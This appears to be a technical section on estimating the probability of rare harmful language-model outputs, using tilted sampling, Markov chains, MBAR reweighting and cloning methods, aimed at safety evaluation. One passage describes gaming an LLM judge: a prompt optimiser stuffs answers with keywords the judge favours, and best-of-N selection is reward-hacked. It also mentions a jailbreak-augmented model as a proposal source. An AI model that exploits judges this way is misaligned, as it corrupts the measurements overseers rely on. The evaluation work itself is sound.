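### Scores that add up and scores known only at the end

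The physics theory assumes that the score is a sum of one contribution per step. Word counts and the log-probability of a completion both have this form. One of Yang and colleagues' test events depends on a profanity classifier that gives each token a fixed weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. The classifier's logit is therefore a sum over tokens, but its probability is not.

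A verdict is available only once the text is finished, and it adds at most 1 to the score however long the text is. So ln Z(λ) lies between 0 and λ, and ln Z(λ)/T tends to ψ(λ) = 0 for every λ as T grows. A rate function computed from this ψ contains no information about p. Extrapolating with a rate function therefore requires an additive score and some reason to think that a particular value of that score means harm. Reweighting at a fixed length works with either a verdict or an additive score.

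Any end-of-text score can be rewritten as a sum by scoring the text after every token and adding up the changes. But each change may depend on everything written so far, which the simpler versions of the theory rule out. Rewriting the score this way also helps a sampler only if scores on unfinished text are informative.

The perfect score for unfinished text would be the probability that its completion will be harmful. Yang and colleagues point out that this probability equals p before the first token, so computing the score would include solving the original problem. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies learned approximations of this score, called twist functions, to language models.

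A judge's score on unfinished text is a poor substitute because it measures only the harm already written, and most openings score similarly low. Liu and colleagues tried using such a score to guide a population method on toxic stories. By their variance estimates, the method needed about 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling when guided by a toxicity classifier alone. The two best variants they highlight grouped early text by the language model's internal activations and switched to the classifier later, and these needed roughly half as many samples as direct sampling.

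### When the judge is wrong

So far the verdict has been correct by definition. In practice it comes from a classifier that makes mistakes, and for rare events false alarms are the main problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in terms of harm is

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

where sensitivity is the share of harmful completions that the judge catches. Suppose harm has a true probability of 10⁻⁶, the judge catches all of it, and it wrongly flags one safe completion in 10,000. The flagged rate is then 1.01×10⁻⁴, about 100 times the true value, and 99% of the flagged completions are harmless. Missed harm does less damage to the estimate. A judge that catches only 80% makes it 20% too low.

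Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) face a milder version of this problem in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, where they estimate the share of Pinterest views that go to content breaking the site's rules. When the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are false positives. They can correct for this by solving the formula for p, which is called the Rogan–Gladen correction. This is impractical when p is 10⁻⁶, because estimating p to within 10% would require knowing the false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴ to within 10⁻⁷, which would take about 10¹⁰ safe completions with trustworthy labels.

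Tilting by the judge's own rating makes these mistakes common in the sample, because the tilt favours any output the judge rates highly, whether or not the rating is correct. If real harm and false alarms have the same ratings, the tilt multiplies both by the same factor, and the false alarms still outnumber the real harm by 100 to 1. If the false alarms are rated one logit higher, a tilt of λ = 2 raises the ratio to about 740 to 1.

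Other ways of optimising against a judge have the same effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimiser that found which keywords a judge favoured and wrapped every answer in boilerplate full of them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that sample several answers and favour those that a reward model rates highly. As the selection gets stronger, true quality typically rises and then falls. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a similar method that first applies a safety filter, whose errors let unsafe answers into the pool the reward model chooses from.

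For estimation, the remedy is to use the judge's score only to guide sampling, and to have a person or a much more careful judge relabel the flagged samples. The new label replaces h in the formula, but the weights do not change because they depend only on the score. Similarly, the risk model in the Pinterest system affects which items enter the sample but never labels them. When an estimate jumps, experts review the flagged items that influence it most. Dobi and colleagues also add a small constant to every item's sampling weight so that even items the risk model scores as harmless can be drawn.

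Relabelling can take a lot of reading. A 10% error requires about 100 truly harmful completions, so if only 1% of flagged samples are real, someone has to read about 10,000 of them. Direct sampling would require just as much reading, so the tilt only reduces how much text has to be generated. A better score, or a lightweight second judge to remove the obvious mistakes, would reduce the reading too.

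Relabelling flagged samples also doesn't correct for harm that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check AI agents handling transactions, includes a set of conversations in which the judge flagged nothing. Reweighting cannot recover the true rate from that set, and only independent human labels can bound it. Reviewers should therefore also read a random selection of unflagged samples, though this only finds missed harm that the tilt has made reasonably common. Liu and colleagues show how estimates can fail otherwise, using samples that two other methods had aimed at stories above a high toxicity threshold. At that threshold, both methods' estimates were within 8% of the direct-sampling value. When the same samples were reused to estimate the probability of passing a lower threshold, both estimates were about 60% too low.

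## Sampling tilted completions by regrowing text, and recovering probabilities

A Markov chain can sample from the tilted ensemble without computing Z(λ). It starts from an ordinary completion, then repeatedly proposes a change and accepts or rejects it by a rule that compares the two versions. With the right rule, the share of time the chain spends on each completion approaches that completion's tilted probability. The rule uses only the ratio of the two versions' tilted probabilities, so Z(λ) cancels.

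Dorman and colleagues use a version called transition path sampling, which chemists developed for rare molecular events such as chemical reactions. *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling* (Falkner, Coretti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to take a trajectory that already shows the event, pick a point on it, alter the motion there, and simulate a new trajectory forwards and backwards in time. Language models generate text only forwards, so the text version regrows only the part after the chosen point.

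### One step of the chain

Suppose the current completion x has T tokens and every completion has the same length. One step goes as follows:

1. Choose one of the T positions at random as the cut.
2. Keep the text before the cut and let the model write the rest again, at its usual sampling settings.
3. Compute the score of the new completion x′.
4. Accept x′ with probability min(1, exp(λ × (s(x′) − s(x)))). After a rejection, keep x and record it again.

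For example, suppose λ = 0.5 and the score falls from 6 to 4. The software accepts the new text with probability exp(0.5 × (−2)) = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. It always accepts a move from 4 to 6. The repeats in step 4 matter because the chain leaves high-scoring completions least often, so recording only the accepted moves would undercount them.

Conference slides by Dorman and colleagues show two steps on real text. The query is "The sky is" and the score is a readability index that rises with longer words and sentences. The first completion, "blue and cloudy. What day is it?", scores −3.86. The model keeps "blue" and continues with "radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26, so the chain accepts it. The next proposal changes "dazzling" to "cloudy" and scores 0.91. Its acceptance probability is 0.87, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.1. The random number drawn is 0.94, so the chain rejects the change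 and counts the "dazzling" version a second time.

### Why the model's probabilities cancel

The acceptance rule is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general recipe for Markov chains. The recipe ensures that, in the long run, the chain moves from x to x′ as often as from x′ to x, a property called detailed balance. To achieve this, it accepts a proposal with probability min(1, r), where

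r = [p_λ(x′) / p_λ(x)] × [q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)]

and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The second fraction compensates for proposals that are easier to make in one direction than in the other.

Write u for the text before the cut, v for the old ending and v′ for the new one, and let T′ be the length of the new completion. The tilted probability of the old completion is p(u) p(v | u) exp(λ s(x)) / Z(λ), and the new one has the same form with v′ and s(x′). The chance of choosing this cut and then writing v′ is (1/T) × p(v′ | u). For the reverse move it is (1/T′) × p(v | u). Putting these into r gives

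r = [p(v′ | u) exp(λ s(x′))] / [p(v | u) exp(λ s(x))] × [p(v | u) / T′] / [p(v′ | u) / T]

The model's probabilities for the two endings each appear once above the line and once below. What remains is

r = exp(λ × (s(x′) − s(x))) × T/T′

The model already proposes endings in proportion to their original probabilities, so the accept-or-reject step only has to apply the tilt. The chain therefore uses token probabilities only if the score does, and Dorman and colleagues point out that the method can evaluate models whose weights are secret. The interface must still let the user supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

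### Answers of different lengths

The factor T/T′ equals 1 when all completions have the same length, but chat models stop when they sample an end marker, so their completions vary in length. If a proposal is twice as long as the current completion, the factor halves r, because the longer text has twice as many possible cuts and the reverse move picks the required cut half as often.

If the factor is left out, the chain visits each completion in proportion to its tilted probability times its length. This error would be serious in safety work, because refusals are often short and harmful answers are often long. A 500-token answer would appear ten times too often relative to a 50-token refusal.

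Chemists have made this mistake in published methods. Falkner and colleagues compared two variants of transition path sampling that omitted the length ratio with a long direct simulation of a particle crossing an energy barrier. Both variants gave the wrong distribution of trajectories until they were corrected. The error was less visible with higher barriers, which is why one of the methods originally seemed to work. Weighting each trajectory by 1/length afterwards corrects the other method's results.

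The pseudocode in Dorman and colleagues' paper has no length ratio because it uses a fixed length. When answers can stop early, a simple alternative to computing the ratio is to pad every completion with blanks to the maximum length and choose the cut from all positions, including the blanks. The ratio is then always 1, and a cut among the blanks leaves the completion unchanged and generates no text.

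### Combining several tilts

Samples from one strong tilt give a poor estimate of Z(λ), so Dorman and colleagues sample a series of tilts, from zero up to the strongest, chosen so that neighbouring tilts produce some of the same scores. *Using Bayes formula to estimate rates of rare events* (Terrier, Marinica and Athènes, 2015) describes the same two stages in molecular work, which are to change the path distribution gradually and then reweight all the data together.

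The joint reweighting method is the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, or MBAR, which Shirts and Chodera (2008), in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*, introduced for simulations and laboratory data. Suppose tilt λ_k supplies N_k completions and the total is N. MBAR pools them and treats the pool as draws from one mixture in which tilt k has the share N_k/N, as *Statistically optimal continuous free energy surfaces from biased simulations and multistate reweighting* (2020) spells out. The importance weight of a completion is its original probability divided by its probability under the mixture. The original probability cancels again, which leaves

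w(x) = 1 / Σ_k [(N_k/N) × exp(λ_k s(x)) / Z(λ_k)]

As with a single tilt, adding up the weights of the harmful completions and dividing by N gives the harm probability. The same pool gives an equation for each partition function:

Z(λ_j) = (1/N) × Σ_n w(x_n) exp(λ_j s(x_n))

Every weight on the right contains all the unknown Z values, so the equations must be solved together. A simple solver starts with a guess for the values, computes the weights, uses them to update the values, and repeats until the values stop changing. Shirts and Chodera note that the solution is unique except for one common multiplier, which is fixed here by Z(0) = 1. According to *Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* (2020), MBAR provably has the lowest variance of any estimator that uses the same data and is unbiased in the limit of many samples.

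In the toy example, where each of 100 tokens is bad with probability 0.1, we can pool equal numbers of samples from λ = 0, 0.81 and 1.35. A completion with 30 bad tokens then gets a weight of 6.0×10⁻⁷, and one with 10 bad tokens gets a weight of 2.9. No weight can exceed 3, because a third of the pool comes from the unmodified model. In general, the largest possible weight is N/N₀, where N is the total number of samples in the pool and N₀ is the number drawn directly from the unmodified model. These direct samples protect against the enormous weights that appear when a tilt misses one kind of harm, but the estimate only includes that harm if some of them contain it.

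### Checking the overlap

MBAR fails if the tilts are too far apart, because nothing in the data then links one Z value to the next. The standard check is an overlap matrix. *Alchemical Free Energy Estimators and Molecular Dynamics Engines*, a comparison of drug-binding calculations, explains each entry as the probability that a sample from one setting could have come from another. For two tilts i and j, the entry is the average, over completions drawn at tilt j, of

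N_i p_λi(x) / Σ_k N_k p_λk(x)

Dorman and colleagues require an overlap of at least 0.03 between neighbouring tilts, a cutoff they take from *Guidelines for the analysis of free energy calculations* (Klimovich, Shirts and Mobley, 2015). In the toy example, equal numbers of samples from λ = 0 and λ = 1.35 alone have an overlap of 0.007, below the cutoff. Adding λ = 0.81 between them gives neighbouring overlaps of about 0.11 and 0.18. With 600 independent samples per tilt, adding the middle tilt reduces the relative error in Z(1.35) from about 50% to about 15%.

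Averaging overlap matrices over repeated runs can hide failures. In the drug-binding comparison, all but one of the relevant calculations passed with averaged matrices, but more fell below 0.03 when each run was examined separately.

A good overlap matrix shows only that the tilts are close enough together. It is computed from the sampled scores, so it can look fine even if every chain is stuck in one kind of text whose scores happen to cover a suitable range. Other checks are needed to tell whether the chains have explored properly.

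### The TinyStories experiment

Dorman and colleagues tested the whole procedure in a paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They used TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The two scores were the readability index and the log-probability of the completion. Each score was also the target, so the experiment estimated how often the model writes text that is unusually hard or easy to read, or unusually probable or improbable. It did not use a judge or measure harmful outputs. The slides list a safety measure on a larger model as future work.

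Each completion had 100 tokens. For each score, the researchers ran ten tilts in each direction, with 40,000 steps per tilt. The total of about 8 million steps implies roughly ten separate chains per direction. Each chain began at the weakest tilt and moved to stronger ones, which is called annealing. The last completion at one tilt is a better starting point for the next than a fresh sample, but the tilts have to run one after another, and their samples are weakly correlated.

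A random cut keeps half the text on average, so each step generates about 50 new tokens. Including the 200,000 direct samples added for MBAR, the total was just over 4×10⁸ tokens per score. This was compared with direct sampling using the same number of tokens, which produced about 4.2 million completions.

Direct sampling covered the typical scores well but left many bins in the tails with few or no samples. For readability, it covered only about the range of scores in the training stories. The reweighted estimates extended well beyond that range, and their confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from direct sampling.

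In the summary for general readers, Dorman and colleagues say that 8 million generations were enough to study completions estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples. In their slides, they call this a 10⁸-fold improvement, based on about 10⁶ samples, but with 8 million generations the factor is closer to 10⁷. The factor compares the number of generations used with the number of direct samples needed to see one such completion on average. This is a fair measure of how rare a completion the method can reach, but not of how accurate its estimates are. Direct sampling can check the estimates only down to probabilities of around 10⁻⁶. Below that, confidence in the estimates depends on whether the chains converged.

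### Checking that the chains have converged

A chain that starts from an ordinary completion takes a while to reach the tilted ensemble. Dorman and colleagues therefore discarded the first 10% of each run, known as burn-in. They then compared the chains at each tilt using the Gelman–Rubin statistic. If every chain has explored the same ensemble, their average scores should agree. For long chains, the version in the paper is approximately

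GR ≈ 1 + (variance of the chains' average scores) / (variance of the score within a chain)

They removed all samples from any tilt where GR was 1.1 or more. Many textbooks take the square root of this quantity, so a threshold of 1.1 is stricter here than under the textbook definition.

It is still a weak requirement. The average of n independent scores has 1/n of the variance of a single score, so a chain is about as informative as 1/(GR − 1) independent completions for estimating the average score. At GR = 1.1, a chain of 36,000 recorded steps is only as informative as ten independent completions. The slides give GR values of 1.001, 1.005, 1.009 and 1.14 for four increasing tilts. By the same formula, these correspond to about 1,000, 200, 110 and 7 independent completions, and the chain at the fourth tilt fails the test.

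Such strong correlation is normal for this kind of sampling. *Constrained dynamics of localized excitations causes a non-equilibrium phase transition* (2011), which applies MBAR to trajectories of a simulated glass, kept only every 1,000th trajectory to get an independent set. MBAR's built-in error bars assume independent samples, and *Reweighting from the mixture distribution* (2017) also recommends thinning a chain before using those error bars. *Understanding the Sources of Error in MBAR through Asymptotic Analysis* (Li, Van Koten and Dinner, 2022) derives an error formula that allows for correlation and splits the total error into a contribution from each chain. In its two molecular tests, slow decorrelation within chains accounted for a considerable part of the error.

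Dorman and colleagues used a bootstrap instead. They drew whole chains at random with replacement, recomputed the entire estimate, including the burn-in and Gelman–Rubin steps, and repeated this 100 times. The central 96% of the results gave the confidence interval. Resampling whole chains is sensible because it preserves the correlation within each chain. But ten or so chains is a small number to resample, and if none of them reached some region of text, the interval will not reflect its absence. The Gelman–Rubin statistic can also fail to detect this problem, since chains that all miss the same region can agree perfectly.

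Their most informative check compared the estimates from the first half of the steps at each tilt with those from the full run. Most changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly as much as the final estimate, which means the first half had given either almost nothing or about twice the final value. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the tail estimates could still change substantially with more steps but probably have the right order of magnitude. That seems plausible for this model, but doubling the run once is not much evidence, and estimates that changed this much may well change again.

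The changes were also comparable to the half-width of the confidence intervals, or slightly smaller, so errors from incomplete convergence mattered about as much as random scatter. The paper recommends running longer chains because this reduces both, while running more chains reduces only the scatter.

The researchers repeated the readability test on four other story openings, chosen to span the range from easiest to hardest, with 20,000 steps per tilt. In nearly every case, the reweighted estimates reached further into the tails than direct sampling. The exception was the low-readability-score tail for one opening, where they suggest a different annealing schedule might have helped. A safety evaluation might cover hundreds of queries, which is too many to tune by hand. They mention the option of moving to the next tilt automatically once the Gelman–Rubin statistic falls below a threshold.

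### How the chains get stuck

Chains with a strong tilt towards hard-to-read text often got stuck in repetition. One completion introduces a character called "Trurururu" and then repeats "ru" dozens of times. The readability index depends partly on the number of characters per word, so a very long word scores very high. The model also gives such text a high probability, because once a pattern has repeated a few times, another repetition is likely. From there almost every proposal scores lower, and the chain rejects it.

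This kind of text is useful for studying how the model behaves far from its training data, and Dorman and colleagues suggest that a simple limit on repeated tokens could filter it out. It is a problem for estimation because the Gelman–Rubin filter removes tilts whose chains got stuck in different places. These are likely to be the strongest tilts, which were meant to supply the rarest completions, so estimates for the far tail must then rely on the weaker tilts that remain.

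Using weaker tilts from the start also has a drawback. The paper's rule of thumb is to use tilts up to about 10^(−m) if the most extreme scores are around 10^m. Taken literally, this keeps λ × score near 1, which makes a rare event only a few times more common. Making a one-in-a-million event common requires λ times the gap between the event's score and the average score to be at least 13, so the rule is at most a starting point for safety work.

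Another weakness is that early tokens rarely change. The fifth token of a 100-token completion changes only if the cut falls in the first five positions, which happens in 5% of steps. Such a cut also discards nearly all the text that produced the high score, so the replacement is usually ordinary text with a lower score. If the lower score reduces the acceptance probability to exp(−10), the chain accepts about one such proposal in 22,000. The fifth token would then change about once every 440,000 steps, and the experiment ran 40,000 steps per tilt.

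The published pseudocode makes this slightly worse because it always keeps at least one token of the completion, so the first token never changes during a run. This may hardly matter when the completion continues a story, but in many chat models the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses or complies. Allowing a cut before the first token fixes this error, but not the underlying difficulty.

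Suppose an answer is harmful with probability 10⁻⁶, and whether it is harmful depends entirely on its first token. Only 1% of cuts in a 100-token refusal replace that token, and the unmodified model generates the replacement text whatever the value of λ. The expected number of harmful answers proposed in eight million steps is therefore 0.08. Direct sampling could draw 4.2 million answers with about the same number of tokens, and about four of them would be harmful.

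### Proposed remedies

Dorman and colleagues suggest several improvements, none of which they tested. One is replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, which runs chains at different tilts at the same time and occasionally offers to swap their completions. For a chain at λ_i holding x_i and a chain at λ_j holding x_j, the swap succeeds with probability

min(1, exp((λ_i − λ_j) × (s(x_j) − s(x_i))))

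For example, if a chain at λ = 0.5 holds a completion scoring 6 and a chain at λ = 0.2 holds one scoring 4, they swap with probability exp(−0.6) ≈ 0.55. A repetitive completion can then move to a weakly tilted chain, which rewrites it easily, while the strongly tilted chain gets a fresh one. Swapping directly addresses stuck chains, but it helps less with rare openings because some chain still has to find one before the others can receive it.

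Infilling models, which write a missing passage given the text on both sides, could change the early tokens while keeping the later text that earned the score. Other proposals would keep the cut-and-regrow step but have something other than the unmodified model write the new ending. Options in the paper include the same model with a jailbreak added to the query, a smaller model, and a copy trained to produce extreme scores. If g is the distribution that writes the endings, the model's probabilities no longer cancel, and the ratio becomes

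r = exp(λ × (s(x′) − s(x))) × (T/T′) × [p(v′ | u) / g(v′ | u)] × [g(v | u) / p(v | u)]

The last two factors correct for endings that g generates more or less often than the original model does. Computing them requires token probabilities from both models, so this version would not work on a closed model that returns only text. If g is a smaller model, the large model can evaluate each proposal in a single pass instead of generating it token by token. But small differences between the two models multiply over a long ending. If g gives each token of a new ending 1.1 times the probability that the original model does, then over 50 tokens the correction is about 1/117, and the chain rejects most such proposals unless the score rises sharply or the old ending has a similar correction.

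A copy trained to match the tilted ensemble exactly would produce independent samples without a chain. Dorman and colleagues note that the usual training methods do not guarantee such a match, whereas the chain will reach the right distribution if it runs for long enough. An imperfect copy could still be a good source of proposals, and training one copy on many queries would spread the training computation across them.

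## Cloning and splitting: estimating with a population of partial completions

Cloning generates many completions in parallel and, while they are still unfinished, deletes some and replaces them with copies of others, whereas a Markov chain repeatedly revises one finished completion. A single cloning run yields both samples from the tilted ensemble and an estimate of Z(λ), so it doesn't need a separate reweighting stage like MBAR.

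### The cloning algorithm

*Direct evaluation of large-deviation functions* (Giardinà, Kurchan and Peliti, 2006) adapted the idea from a simulation method in quantum mechanics and tested it on particles that hop in one direction around a ring. The computation took tens of minutes, and the results agreed closely with the known exact solution. Statisticians call this kind of procedure a particle filter or sequential Monte Carlo. *Limit theorems for cloning algorithms* (Angeli, Grosskinsky and Johansen, 2019) uses that connection to bound the procedure's errors.

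For text, the algorithm keeps N partial completions, called clones, and grows them all by one token at a time:

```
start with N empty completions and Z = 1
for t = 1 to T:
    for each clone i:
        draw its next token from the model
        w[i] = exp(λ × change in its score)
    W = average of w[1], ..., w[N]
    Z = Z × W
    if t < T:
        draw N new clones with replacement,
        picking clone i with probability w[i] / (N × W)
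return Z, the final clones and their last weights w
```

A completion that reaches its end marker early stays in the population. Its score no longer changes, so its weight is 1 at every later step.

A run with four clones and three tokens is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose each token is "bad" with probability 1/4, the score counts bad tokens, and exp(λ) = 3, so λ ≈ 1.10. A bad token (B) then has weight 3, and any other token (G) has weight 1.

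| Token | Clones after writing it | Weights | Average | Clones after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G, B, G, G | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 1.5 | B, B, G, G |
| 2 | BG, BB, GG, GB | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2 | BB, BB, GB, BG |
| 3 | BBG, BBB, GBG, BGG | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 1.5 | (none) |

The estimate of Z(λ) is the product of the averages, 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5. The exact value is (0.75 + 0.25 × 3)³ ≈ 3.4.

The same run gives a tail probability. As with any tilted samples, each harmful completion counts with the factor exp(−λ s(x)), and here it also counts in proportion to its last weight:

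estimate of p = Z × Σᵢ [wᵢ / (N W)] × exp(−λ s(xᵢ)) × h(xᵢ)

Let "harmful" mean at least two bad tokens. Then BBG contributes 1/6 × 3⁻² and BBB contributes 3/6 × 3⁻³, so the estimate is 4.5 × (1/54 + 1/54) = 0.167. The exact probability is 0.156, but such close agreement is luck with four clones.

If every completion counts as a hit, the formula should give 1, but in this run it gives 0.67 because the population lost GGG, which has 42% of the original probability. It would be a mistake to correct for this by dividing the original estimate by 0.67. The probabilities would then add up to one, but the estimate would change to 0.25 and the method would be biased.

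### Why the product is unbiased

The estimate of Z(λ) is correct on average for any number of clones. The proof uses V(u), the average of exp(λ × score still to come) over the model's own continuations of a partial completion u. V equals Z(λ) before the first token and 1 after the last. The proof tracks the product of the current estimate and the average of V over the clones throughout the run. The estimate starts at 1, so this product starts at Z(λ).

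Writing a token does not change this quantity on average, provided each clone's new V is multiplied by its new weight, because V(u) is defined as the average of w × V(new text) over the possible next tokens.

Resampling does not change it on average either. Clone i gets wᵢ/W copies on average, while the estimate gains a factor of W, and the two W's cancel:

W × (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ/W) V(uᵢ) = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ V(uᵢ)

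So the quantity has the same expected value, Z(λ), at every step. At the end every V is 1, so the quantity equals the estimate, whose expected value is therefore Z(λ). Each clone carries its full text, so its tokens may depend on everything before them. The same argument covers the tail probability if we replace the final value of 1 with exp(−λ s(x)) × h(x), which makes the starting value the per-query harm probability. Liu and colleagues use these two steps to prove that their population method is unbiased, and their proof allows the copying rule to depend on anything the run has already produced.

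The logarithm of the estimate is biased. Physicists usually want ln Z(λ)/T, and *Finite-time and finite-size scalings in the evaluation of large-deviation functions* (Nemoto, Guevara Hidalgo and Lecomte, 2018) shows that the systematic error in its estimate shrinks as 1/N. When combining several runs, it is therefore better to average the estimates before taking the logarithm.

Resampling makes the method efficient. In the toy example with 100 tokens, each bad with probability 0.1, and λ ≈ 1.35, the variance of the weights at a single step is 0.44 times their squared mean. When the population resamples after every token, these relative variances approximately add, so the squared relative error of Z(λ) is about 44/N. With a thousand clones, the relative error is about 21%. Without resampling, each completion's weights multiply along its length, and the relative variance grows to about 1.44¹⁰⁰,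 or 10¹⁶. Averaging exp(λ s(x)) over ordinary completions would take about 2×10¹⁷ completions to reach the same error. The tail estimate is noisier than the estimate of Z(λ), however, partly because the final clones share ancestors.

### Tilting each token as well

Giardinà and colleagues also tilt the moves themselves in their ring of particles. In a language model, the equivalent is to choose the next token with probability proportional to p(token | text so far) × exp(λ × change in score). The clone's weight is then K, the sum of these products over the vocabulary. The K factors are the importance weights needed when tilting one token at a time. In the toy example, K is 9/7 for every clone at every step, so all clones have equal weight and the estimate of Z(λ) is exact.

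This version requires the change in score for every possible next token. A list of bad words gives these changes immediately, but a judge would have to score 50,000 candidate texts per clone per step, so the simpler version in the pseudocode is the practical choice for most safety scores. Giardinà and colleagues use the simpler version in their other example, a particle bouncing between fixed obstacles.

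Lecomte and Tailleur (2007), in *A numerical approach to large deviations in continuous-time*, extend the cloning algorithm to systems that change at random moments instead of in regular steps. Language models already generate text in steps, but the paper's simple interpretation of Z(λ) still applies. If the population size isn't held constant, it grows or shrinks according to the weights, and its final size divided by its initial size estimates Z(λ). In the toy example Z(λ) is 8.2×10¹⁰, so a thousand clones would become about 8×10¹³, which is why practical versions cap the number of clones.

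The other is a less noisy way to estimate ln Z(λ). The slope of ln Z(λ) is the average score in the tilted ensemble, so one can measure that average at several values of λ and integrate from λ = 0. In one of their models, this converged with runs more than ten times shorter. However, the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, and the method requires a separate run at each value of λ.

### Ancestry collapse

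Each extra copy of one clone replaces another, so over repeated rounds the population descends from fewer and fewer of the original clones. This happens even if the weights are all equal, because drawing 1,000 clones with replacement from 1,000 leaves out about 37% of them by chance. After 100 such rounds, the population descends from roughly 20 of the original clones. A clone with an unusual and promising opening, but a score that is not yet higher than the others', has only a 16% chance of having any descendants left after ten rounds.

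Unequal weights make this problem worse. Guevara Hidalgo (2018), in *Cloning Algorithms*, warns that when selection rates fluctuate strongly, a single clone can take over a population of constant size. Giardinà and colleagues saw the effect of shared ancestry in their simulations of particles on a ring, where a traffic jam formed in nearly the same place in all clones in a run. This did not affect their estimate of the current, because the current does not depend on where the jam is. The opening of a chat answer matters much more. If every surviving clone descends from one that began with a refusal, the run contains almost no information about answers that comply. The method is still unbiased, but most runs then give estimates that are too low, and a few give estimates that are far too high.

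One remedy is to resample only when the weights have become uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one clone has nearly all the weight. In the hand-worked run, the first set of weights gives an ESS of 36/12 = 3, out of a maximum of 4. A common rule is to resample only when the ESS falls below N/2, which would have skipped resampling in the first round. When resampling is skipped, each clone keeps its weight, which is then multiplied by its next weight. The estimate stays unbiased because the decision to resample uses only the current weights.

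The way copies are drawn also affects how much ancestry is lost. With independent draws, a clone that should get 2.3 copies on average gets none about 10% of the time. Nemoto and colleagues describe rounding up or down at random instead, so that an expected 13.2 copies becomes 13 with probability 0.8 and 14 with probability 0.2. If all weights are equal, every clone then gets exactly one copy and no ancestry is lost. Systematic resampling, a standard variant, ensures that the rounded numbers add up to N.

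Another option is to avoid duplicates altogether. Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, estimate the probability that a model's text begins in a given way after a fixed conversion, such as from tokens to words. Their method lists every useful one-symbol extension of every partial text and samples a subset without repeats. It always keeps the heaviest extensions, with their weights unchanged. It keeps a random selection of the rest and raises their weights to make up for those dropped. On encyclopedia text, its estimates had less variance for the same computation than those of particle filters that draw with replacement. For cloning, it has the same drawback as tilting each token, because all those extensions have to be scored.

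### What copying costs

Cloning a partial completion requires almost no computation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, stores intermediate results for each token so that it does not have to process the token again. A clone has the same text as its parent, so it can use the same stored results, and only the tokens written after cloning need new storage. For Llama-3.1-8B, the stored results take about 130 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so 1,000 clones of 500 tokens would fill about 65 gigabytes if each kept a separate copy. The more ancestry the clones share, the less memory they need.

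Scoring the clones can take more compute than generating them. A judge that reads every clone after every token would run 500,000 times in this example. Resampling every 25 tokens reduces that to 20,000, and the unbiasedness argument still holds with these longer steps. The clones must wait for one another each time they are resampled, whereas direct samples can run independently. On a closed model, the interface must also be able to continue an answer it is given the start of, as it must for the Markov chain.

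### Splitting by thresholds

Aguilar and Gatto treat "cloning" and "splitting" as two names for the same algorithms. More often, splitting means a version that uses score thresholds in place of exponential weights. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses it to find improbable causal explanations of data, cites a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris as a source of the method. Choose rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_m, with the last one defining the event. Then

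P(s ≥ L_m) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_m | s ≥ L_(m−1))

With six well-placed levels, a probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes six factors of 0.1, each of which is easy to estimate.

In practice nobody knows the right levels beforehand, so adaptive versions set them from the population's scores. For example, an adaptive version can draw 1,000 completions and set the first level at the score that the best 100 reach. It discards the rest, copies the 100 until there are 1,000 again, randomly alters the copies while keeping each at or above the level, and repeats. Once the next level would pass the target, it uses the target instead and measures the share of completions that reach it. Eshra and colleagues choose their intermediate events this way for black-box models.

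In the ideal case, each round starts with N independent completions drawn from exactly the right conditional distribution. The squared relative error of one factor is then (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 N) = 9/N, by the same formula as for direct sampling, and the total over six rounds is about 54/N. With N = 1,000, the relative error is √0.054, or about 23%, after roughly 6,000 completions. Direct sampling would need 18.5 million for the same accuracy. The size of the factors has little effect on the number of completions needed. With factors of 0.5, there are 20 rounds and the squared relative error is about 20/N, so a 10% relative error takes about 40,000 completions, compared with about 32,000 for factors of 0.1.

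Splitting uses a hard threshold, so it discards completions that score below the level even if the judge would call them harmful. This makes the estimate too low, even with an infinite population. The exponential weight used in tilting only makes such completions less common. To correct the estimate for splitting, have the judge check the discarded completions as well, and add the share that is harmful in each round, multiplied by the factors up to that point.

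### Why copies need fresh randomness

If someone runs the procedure on finished completions but skips the alteration step, the first round leaves 100 distinct completions, the second leaves 10, and the third leaves a thousand identical copies of one. The estimate is then 10⁻³, which is as low as 1,000 direct samples could reach, so copying alone has added no information.

The Markov chain's cut-and-regrow step can change the copies, provided it accepts a new version only if its score still reaches the current level. With padding to a fixed length, this acceptance rule needs no other factor. The 54/N figure assumes that this step has made the copies nearly independent, which can take many repetitions. If the copies still resemble their parents, the real error is larger.

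Clones of a partial completion diverge without any special step because each draws its own next tokens. At each checkpoint, Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble sampling, sorts the partial completions into groups with similar prospects, gives every group about the same number of clones, and divides each group's total probability equally among its clones. A lone clone with probability 10⁻⁴ in a promising group might become 100 clones with probability 10⁻⁶ each. Every token comes from the unmodified model, and the estimate is the total probability of the clones that end up harmful.

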